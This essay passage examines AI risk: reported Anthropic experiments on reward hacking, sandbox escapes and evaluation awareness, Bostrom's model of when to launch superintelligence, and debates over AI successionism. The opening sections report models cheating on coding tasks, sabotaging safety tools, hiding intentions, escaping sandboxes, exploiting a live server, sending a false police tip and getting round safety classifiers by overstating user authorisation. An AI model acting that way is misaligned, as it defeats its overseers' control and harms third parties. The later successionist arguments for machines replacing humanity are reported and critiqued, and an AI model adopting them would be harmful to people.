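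An experiment from November 2025 is more worrying because the bad behaviour spread from one kind of task to others. Anthropic's researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where cheating worked. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either, and that it hid dangerous intentions 70% of the time.

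Anthropic tested its newer models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, which is still more than fifty scenarios.

Some models also got out of their test environments by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that this scan had missed. It then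 scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases on live websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. Claude Haiku 4.5, working on example tasks, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. In their own report, the police said that the tip went to spam and that Anthropic did not discover it for more than two months.

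Anthropic calls most of the website behaviour persistence, meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. This is a modest version of instrumental convergence, since access to a server helps with many tasks. But the models seem to have been trying to finish the work people had given them, and nothing in these incidents suggests a plan to gain power for later. The false tip may not have been an attempt to deceive, since Anthropic thinks Claude was making up example content.

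The lower escape rates are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit. They judged that in 43% of transcripts it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how far, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, but it might also escape from a sandbox only because it thinks the sandbox is part of a game.

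Some evidence comes from monitoring everyday use rather than from staged tests. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it caught rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

The blackmail tests covered models from several companies, but the other measurements are all of Anthropic's models, and most come from Anthropic itself. Together, the results show that training can produce systems that break rules to reach a goal, and that further training can make this much rarer. But they do not establish that a superintelligence would try to take over, because no tested system was capable of taking over and the worst behaviour occurred in situations researchers set up.

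The good results don't show that a superintelligence would be safe, either. A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to cause harm unnoticed, but a superintelligence would have them almost by definition. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

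### Dangers on both lists

Bostrom's 2002 paper, published in a transhumanist journal, already covered several of the dangers that now occupy AI-safety researchers, including badly programmed superintelligence, deliberate misuse of powerful technology, and control of the first superintelligence by a small group. But among the ways intelligent life might go extinct suddenly, Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first and superintelligence fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone shuts down. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%.

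In his 2005 defence of posthuman dignity, Bostrom proposed an early version of a modern remedy. He wrote that a programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be safer than the alternative. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic attempts something similar for much weaker systems, with numbered claims and stated limitations.

AI-safety researchers have since added experiments and a more developed theory of how AI systems come to have the wrong goals. They largely no longer fear that progress might stop, and some now recommend stopping it.

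| Danger | Who or what causes it | Who is harmed | Usual remedy | Who stresses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans or stagnation | Governments, mass movements or economic collapse | People who could have become posthuman | Freedom to enhance, continued growth | Transhumanists |
| Unequal or forced enhancement | Markets, employers, parents or states | Unenhanced people, and children who had no say | Wide access and free choice; critics prefer bans | Critics of transhumanism, with replies from transhumanists |
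| A self-improving upload | One former human with a sudden lead | Everyone else | Preventing any one mind from getting far ahead | Transhumanists |
| Competition among fast-copying minds | Selection for output alone | Minds that value anything else, perhaps all conscious ones | Worldwide coordination, possibly a singleton | Transhumanists; AI-risk writers have a related worry |
| A machine with the wrong goal | The machine and the people who trained it | Potentially everyone | Alignment, testing, limits on development | AI-risk writers, and Bostrom in 2002 |
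| Misuse | People with harmful aims | Their targets, potentially everyone | Safeguards, restricted access, better defences | Both |
| Concentrated power | Whoever controls the leading AI | Everyone outside that group | Legal and political checks on companies and states | AI-risk writers, and Bostrom in 2002 |

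## What delay costs people now alive

Even a temporary halt to AI development could harm people who hope to become posthuman, because they need to be alive when that becomes possible. A woman of 75 might agree that thirty more years of safety research would make superintelligence much less dangerous, but she would probably not live to see the result.

Bostrom described this conflict in 2002, at the end of his discussion of shrieks, the futures that achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. He wrote that many people very much want not to die and would like the chance to become posthuman. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would count as an existential disaster, since almost everyone now alive would have died first. Life extension could prevent this, as could cryonics, if it worked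 and enough people signed up. Bostrom said this raised a profound problem about value, but he did not decide whether "desirable" should have this meaning.

The value of delay depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, while on an impersonal view, the interests of people who might exist later count too. A long delay that makes AI safer may be well worth it on the impersonal view but disastrous on the person-affecting one.

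### Why the impersonal view favours safety

In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) started from the impersonal view. Very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay means a great many good lives never happen. Bostrom still concluded that utilitarians should care about safety rather than developing technology as fast as possible, because the future is so long that a delay takes away only a tiny part of it.

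Suppose a good future would last a billion years. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about one hundredth of it on average. On these invented figures, the lower risk would justify a delay of up to about ten million years. The same reasoning supports maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome.

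Bostrom added that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of this conclusion. They also have a strong reason to want safety, since a disaster that killed everyone would end their chance of a very long life. But they can't wait ten million years, and in 2003 he had not worked out how long they should wait.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how delay would affect only people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will certainly die before long without it. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone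 will die if nobody builds it.

His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the difference between world life expectancy and the median age. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. That works out at about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Where x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

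(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be about 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting, and waiting might make the launch far safer.

### How long to wait

In his next model, people's yearly chance of dying is constant at m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and falls to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance that a launch would kill everyone starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r as safety research proceeds, so after t years it is p = p₀e^(−rt).

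The best launch time comes from comparing the costs and benefits of waiting slightly longer. For each extra year, or fraction of one, a person gains:

- the time itself, at a rate of 1 year per year
- a safer launch, worth rp/m₁, because the risk falls at a rate of rp and success is worth 1/m₁ years of life

She also risks dying before the launch. That costs her m₀(1 − p)/m₁, the chance of death multiplied by the years she could have expected from the launch. She should stop waiting when the cost equals the benefits:

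1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Solving this for p gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Solving for the time at which the risk reaches that level gives the formula in Bostrom's appendix:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is already below the launch level, the best wait is zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The launch level is then 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. Someone in the model has a 21% chance of dying during the wait, but her chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 64%, compared with 50% if the launch happened immediately.

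The table shows Bostrom's results for some other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are unnecessary when progress is very fast and often pointless when it is very slow. For someone nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, who puts the initial risk at 99% and expects it to fall by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years. That is about as long as the halt that would give a child born in 2027 ten years of research. But following the formula would then mean launching at a risk of 69%, which Yudkowsky and Soares would surely refuse to do.

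The waits are probably too short, because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, with 2.5% of people dying each year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year. That is less than 0.8% of the world's population, since most people die old. Whether to wait one more year depends on how many people would die in that year. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for the ageing of people now alive, the best wait in the 50% example is about 17 years instead of 9.4.

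### Discounting and better lives

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about things that are further in the future, and Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3% a year. This raises the best wait in the example from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the paper's most striking number, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch, which falls from 97% to about 44% at a 3% discount rate. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years at full value, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18.

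Discounting can also make the best wait much longer when safety research is slow. If a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years, by which time everyone the calculation is about would be dead. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely causes very long delays unless the rate is high, but that is true only if safety research makes reasonable progress.

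A better life after the launch shortens the best wait. If later life is twice as good as life now, and the discount rate is still 3%, the best wait in the example falls to 6.7 years. If it is ten times as good, the wait is 4.1 years. Even someone who expected infinitely better life would wait about three and a half years, until the risk had fallen to 34%, because she would want a good chance of reaching it.

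When later life is much better, impatient people have a reason to hurry. If life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate, which measures impatience, from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

### Going fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once someone has built general AI, followed by diminishing returns. Until then, researchers can study only theory and weaker systems. Afterwards they could test the real system and use it to help with their work. He sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and be ready to pause before deploying it widely.

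In one of his scenarios, general AI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20% and nobody can change when the system arrives, the best pause before launch is about four months, and the launch carries a risk of about 8%. If developers could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to take it and pause for 1.3 years, which would mean launching four years earlier at a risk of about 10%.

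The advice to hurry depends on that burst of progress, and Bostrom chose its size for illustration. He could be right that researchers would learn more from studying a real system than from years of theory. But a superintelligence might recognise when it is being tested, as some current models already do, and hide its faults from them.

He also models safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. With these tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. The tests can expose a very dangerous system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

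Someone also has to be able to pause. Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months and that it is unclear who has it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader whose nearest rival is six months behind, and finds that the leader could pause alone for about twelve months before being overtaken. This figure comes largely from the catch-up time built into the model, so it is not good evidence about real companies.

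*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about a late pause. It looks for pauses that keep the danger below a fixed ceiling and end before the leader loses its lead. Among the policies it considers, the best choice is either not to pause or to pause for the whole lead. In its main scenario, keeping below the ceiling would take almost three years of safety learning, but the lead is only one year.

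A pause imposed by governments could last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways it might backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. A pause might also never end. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

### Whether success would bring rejuvenation

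The 97% limit assumes that a successful launch gives everyone about 1,400 more years. But an aligned superintelligence might fail to reverse ageing, or its owners might not share the treatment. For a gain of 20 years, Bostrom's limit falls to 33%.

But the conclusion holds even if the medicine is far from certain to work. Suppose a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of bringing rejuvenation, and otherwise people live their usual 40 years. A successful launch would still be worth 176 years on average, so the highest acceptable risk would be about 77%. At a one in a hundred chance, it would be about 25%. The possible gain is so large that even a small chance of it can outweigh a considerable risk of dying now. Someone who distrusts this reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, where the large number is future people, should be wary of it here too.

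People might also get rejuvenation without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines being confident that other research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people could expect to live that long. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He also doesn't consider cryonics in the 2026 paper, though he named it in 2002 as a way for people to survive a delay. If either worked, more people would survive a delay, so a transhumanist who wants safe AI has an extra reason to support longevity research.

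### Whether only existing people count

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it very uncharacteristic of Bostrom to consider only people alive today. Bostrom's paper shocked Häggström, a mathematician who names Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI. He acknowledges that Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the impersonal view for later work, but he calls it a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and disown it when challenged. He adds that the later work may come too late if a misaligned superintelligence arrives first.

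Counting only people now alive makes a great difference. In the 50% example, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would reduce an existing person's life expectancy from about 910 years to about 813, but it would also cut the risk of extinction from 18.6% to about 6%. A generation willing to give up roughly a tenth of its expected years for people who might come later would therefore wait about twice as long, even if it valued them much less than itself.

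In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic applied the argument to earlier generations. If those generations had considered only their own lives, they should have gambled everything on even a slim chance of immortality, and we might not exist. The critic also asked how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Most politicians would call that a catastrophe, even though it would not shorten the life of anyone now alive.

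Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view a complete account of ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view, and that it helps to work out each part's implications separately. He also argued that voters and governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The critic agreed that they do not show equal concern, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic is right about this, and the loss from a longer wait in the example is small enough for even modest concern for future people to matter.

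Others reject the impersonal argument altogether. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that the possibility of extinction means AI needs a different moral framework from housing, medicine or war. Someone could agree and still favour a long wait if she thought the risk to people now alive was high enough.

### Whether life-years measure what people want

The basic model treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40 years. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He therefore uses estimates from health economics in a version where each extra year adds less value than the one before. With a 3% discount rate and later life twice as good, the best wait in the example rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. But the health economics estimates come from decisions about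 ordinary lifespans, which are weak evidence about how anyone would value several centuries.

Some people think that living much beyond about seventy adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and grants that it would favour a significantly later launch. He suspects that it appeals mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would change.

Häggström's complaint is more basic. He thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, and some people who are dying might accept that risk. If he is right, launching AI for everyone's benefit would be paternalism on an extraordinary scale.

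Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a related objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that a count of life-years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had not done.

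Counting life-years also hides how they are spread among people. In a footnote, Bostrom says x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass his simplest test. Almost nobody would find that launch acceptable, even though it would yield an average of 42 years, two more than never launching.

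### Consent

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then under the formula someone with 8 years left should launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom notes that old, ill, poor or miserable people generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. If a society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, it should launch sooner. This is a serious argument against treating delay as harmless, but the same people would also die if the launch failed, and nobody has asked them whether they want to take the risk.

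Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent, and sees in this a "shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds a superintelligence, but he does not require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. His proposal would give ordinary people a say, which none of the models includes, though a majority could still expose a large minority to a risk that the minority had rejected.

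Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help her make it. He said one can study how different choices would affect people without settling who ought to choose. He also expected the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so people may want to know which way to try to influence it.

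This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But one patient can have an operation that another refuses, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone at the same risk, including people who had said no.

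## Replacement by machines and transformation of people

In Bostrom's calculations, a launch that kills everyone is a total loss, no matter what the machine does afterwards. Some people in the AI industry disagree. Their view, AI successionism, is that machines may rightly replace humanity, even if humans die out. A successionist could call the same launch a success if the machine had a rich inner life and spread it across the galaxy.

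Transhumanists and successionists both look forward to minds far greater than ours. Transhumanists want people or their descendants to become those minds, while successionists expect engineers to build them separately. The two futures might contain the same kinds of beings, living in the same sort of computers, and differ only in where they came from. The views are also hard to separate historically, because some people have held both.

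### From Moravec to the Worthy Successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec combined both ideas in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He described an operation in which a robot surgeon transfers a living brain into a computer one thin layer at a time, so that the patient becomes a machine. He also expected machines that had never been people to take over from us, and he thought of them as our children. He was less alarmed by this than many because he saw these machines as "ourselves in more potent form", in a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, also describes humans disappearing partly because they turn themselves into machines and partly because they lose out to machines.

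Google co-founder Larry Page treated resistance to this future as a prejudice. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he thought people should let digital minds take over, and in 2015 he accused Elon Musk, who disagreed, of "speciesism". The word comes from arguments about animals, where it means giving a creature's interests less weight merely because of its species.

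Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, prefers Moravec's comparison with children. In remarks that Kulveit quotes, he says we guide and teach our children until they become their own beings, and that AI will be no different. But parents let go of a child they know well, who has the same kinds of feelings as they do and will live among other people, and none of this is necessarily true of a machine.

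Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 with the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos. He believes matter is more likely to take forms that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and he wants to speed this process up by developing AI as fast as possible. In his words, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if he is right about the physics, it doesn't follow that the process is good, since destructive events such as forest fires also turn energy into entropy.

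The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Vox also counts Sam Altman among the movement's prominent supporters because he told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", but that remark sounds more like a boast about speed than a wish to see humanity replaced.

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that happens to carry it. The audience applauded loudly when he suggested that people should let a machine carry the flame if it could carry it much further and have kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine.

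People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they didn't necessarily agree. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Over drinks afterwards, Vox's reporter met both transhumanists and successionists. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

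*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places Faggella among successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to a digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

Kulveit suggests a psychological reason why such ideas might spread. Most people who build advanced AI have heard that it could end in catastrophe, and they also want to think of themselves as good, so it would be a relief to decide that the catastrophe was really a cosmic achievement. He acknowledges that explaining why an idea spreads doesn't show whether it is true. His opponents could reply that people are just as eager to believe the universe needs them.

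### Musk's bootloader

Musk's views seem to have changed since his argument with Page. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* cites a tweet from 3 August 2014 in which he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Many readers were appalled. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took him to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples us on its way to colonising the universe. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Émile Torres (2026) records similar reactions from the AI critic Gary Marcus and from Dean Ball of OpenAI.

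The context makes the post harder to interpret. Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that Musk had just adopted "super intelligence", President Trump's name for all AI, so he may not have meant anything more specific by it. Musk was replying to a user who pointed out that he had already used the term in 2014, and he may have been joking about his old tweet. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still voices concern about safety. The metaphor also need not mean that machines will replace humans, since a bootloader stays on the computer after it has done its job.

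But Musk has made other, similar remarks. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* covers a July interview in which he compared people with chimpanzees and found it hard to imagine the chimpanzee being in charge. In February the blogger thezvi (2026) had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. But according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), Musk told a podcast on 1 December that he wanted both humanity and AI to develop. He apparently no longer expects people to stay in control, but that doesn't mean he wants them to die out.

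### A careful argument for replacement

Philosophers had argued for replacement before Faggella's symposium. Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, wrote that the best thing for humans, and for the rest of life on Earth, would be to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gave a more careful argument in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. It has four steps:

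1. People will be able to build artificial minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love and joy.
2. They will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty and our other defects, so these creatures could have much better lives than we do.
3. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if it costs us comparatively little, even if this changes who those generations are.
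4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and would do more good supporting these creatures than supporting humans.

He concludes that we should let our species end and leave the resources to them.

Shiller's argument depends mostly on its third step, which starts from the common belief that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain. A different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffered from the damage would otherwise never have existed. If the damage is still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more, not because we made particular people worse off. Shiller thinks the same reason should lead us to choose the better future when that means creating artificial creatures.

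He rules out force and suicide. People could have fewer children in each generation, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do but does not claim that anyone must do it, and he would not stop people from having children. His argument would not justify launching a machine that killed everyone.

Shiller also considers the objection that struggle and imperfection make life worth living. He replies that people could build imperfect creatures with obstacles to overcome. This is a good reply, but his argument has another problem. Kulveit points out that most people want their children to inherit the future. For them, the end of humanity would be a very great loss even if it were painless, so the third step of Shiller's argument would not apply.

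### Whether the machines would feel anything

Successionists usually argue that value doesn't depend on biology, that machines could have more of it than we do, and that preferring humans is therefore mere bias.

Transhumanists can hardly reject the first claim, since anyone who hopes to live as an upload needs it to be true. But a machine could be highly intelligent and feel nothing, and a universe full of such machines might be as empty as one without life. The 67 experts surveyed in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a median probability of 90% that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle, and 65% that someone will create one by 2100. The sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. Even if the experts are right, the particular machines that replaced us might not be conscious.

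If AI researchers are right about what matters morally, intelligence alone would not give a machine a strong claim to replace humans. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 525 AI researchers rated how much various capacities contribute to whether a being deserves moral consideration. About 41% gave the highest rating to pleasant and unpleasant experience, compared with 14% for intelligence. Another 31% gave intelligence the lowest rating.

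Doubt about consciousness might not stop a determined successionist. If a conscious machine civilisation would be a thousand times as valuable as a human one, and an unconscious one would be worthless, then anyone who simply maximised expected value would favour replacement if the chance of consciousness was above 0.1%. But, as in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, a long delay would lose very little of the future, so they would also have a strong reason to wait and study consciousness first. Successionists who care about the whole future of the universe therefore have less reason to hurry than almost anyone, which makes e/acc's demand for speed hard to justify.

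### Whose value it would be

Even if the machines were conscious, "more value" could mean better lives or just more of them. Suppose the resources for one human life, worth 80, could instead support a thousand digital minds whose lives were barely worth living, at 1 each. The digital minds would then have a total value of 1,000, against 80 for the human. *Eigenism* (2026) discusses this as an AI version of an older puzzle for utilitarians. It proposes that well-being has moral weight only if it is connected with the well-being of others, so a large AI population with no ties to anyone would add little. The proposal avoids the unwelcome result, but it seems to give too little weight to the well-being of a happy hermit, and the well-being of machines with close ties to one another might still count.

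Vox's reporter objects that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. A critic makes a similar complaint in ZNetwork's *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, describing an imaginary "cosmic eye" that approves of the universe more as the amount of value in it rises. This picture treats people as a means of increasing value, when value ought to matter because of what it does for them.

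A machine that loved its life would also be someone, so this objection does not make a machine civilisation worthless. But it means that nobody would lose anything if we never built one, whereas the people the machines replaced could lose everything. *The standard case for delaying AI* accepts both points. It argues that a consistent utilitarian has no inherent preference for a future of biological humans over one of intelligent AIs, but that human extinction would still be terrible for everyone alive when it happened.

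### Whether preferring people is a bias

Page's charge of speciesism has some force. If a machine can suffer, it would be wrong to torture it, whatever it is made of. But a person can give full weight to a machine's pain without agreeing to be replaced by the machine. A woman who refuses to give her house to a happier family is not prejudiced against them. Most parents would save their own child before a stranger's cleverer child, and few of us would think worse of them.

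Partiality needs limits, because racists have also defended their views as a natural preference for their own kind. It seems to justify refusing to hand over what we have much better than it justifies cruelty to others. But if people may favour their own kind, so may machines. Partiality therefore gives people a reason to keep control but doesn't protect them if they lose it.

Some people might come to love artificial beings as they love their families. The philosopher John Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because expecting others to live on after us already gives meaning to what we do. This argument is a reason to have artificial offspring, but not to replace human offspring with them.

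Successionists sometimes answer that the machines could be our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that this argument assumes that moral truths exist, that reason can discover them, and that humans would benefit if machines applied them. The paper finds the evidence for such truths too inconclusive to stake humanity's future on. A machine might also know what is right but fail to do it, as people often do.

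### How much of us would continue

Moravec's "mind children" and the company researcher's "human spirit" both suggest that something of us would survive replacement, but how much would survive depends on the kind of machine.

In the most gradual imagined case, doctors replace a woman's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. At one neuron a second, this would take about 2,700 years; finishing in ten years would mean replacing about 270 every second. She could go on with her life throughout and stop if she changed her mind. By assumption, she would behave exactly as before, so she would report nothing wrong even if her experience were fading. The philosopher David Chalmers found this hard to believe, because she would be rational and attentive yet completely mistaken about her own mind. His argument is a reason for optimism that her experience would survive, but nobody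 has tested it.

An upload made from a scan has the same memories and character as the person scanned, but they arrive all at once in a new place. Even someone who thinks the original person died could accept the upload as that person's heir in a strong sense, since it would know the names of the original's children and want them to be happy.

A model trained on human writing is much further from us. It can use our languages and repeat our jokes, but it doesn't remember being anyone. Libraries also preserve human thought, yet few people would accept human extinction just because libraries would survive. Unlike a library, the model can act, and because human writing includes plenty of cruelty, it matters which parts of its training data guide its actions. Getting the model to act on our better values is largely the alignment problem, so successionists who want human values to live on have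 good reason to care about alignment.

An alien-like optimiser, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine, would share none of our values. Its only connection to us would be that people built it, which is also true of a nuclear bomb. Faggella intends his idea of a worthy successor to exclude such a machine.

| What comes after us | A person's memories | Human values | Could someone alive today become it? |
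|---|---|---|---|
| A brain with its neurons slowly replaced | Kept | Kept | Plausibly |
| An upload from a scan | Copied | Copied | Disputed |
| A model trained on human writing | None | Described, perhaps shared | No |
| An alien-like optimiser | None | None | No |

Uploading belongs to transhumanism and replacement by a trained model to successionism, because a living person could become an upload but could not become the model. This distinction might become less clear over time. Uploads could have digital children who rewrote themselves, and after a thousand generations their descendants might be as strange as the optimiser, with the main difference being that each generation had chosen the next step.

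### Torres on coexistence and replacement

Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, thinks the difference between the two views hides an important similarity. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. If everyone became posthuman, *Homo sapiens* would be terminally but not finally extinct. Someone could therefore campaign against "human extinction" while hoping for a future without humans.

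Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, criticises journalists for focusing on the people who want separate machines to take over. Many in Silicon Valley reject that idea but want transformed versions of themselves to take over. One of Torres's examples is Altman, who signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain after his death. Another is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that uploads might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, while warning that they carry risks.

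Torres divides the programme into two steps, first creating or becoming posthumans and then replacing humanity with them. Supporters of the "coexistence view" accept only the first step, while supporters of the "replacement view" accept both. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, but considers coexistence totally implausible. Torres argues that in a world run by posthumans, ordinary people would have no economic or political use and would take up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes, so there would be no reason to keep them.

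One reason posthumans might keep unenhanced people alive is that it would take very few resources. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so posthumans who used all the rest would hardly miss it. They would also have unenhanced relatives and friends, at least at first. And societies already look after many people who produce nothing, because most of us don't think people have to be useful to have a right to live.

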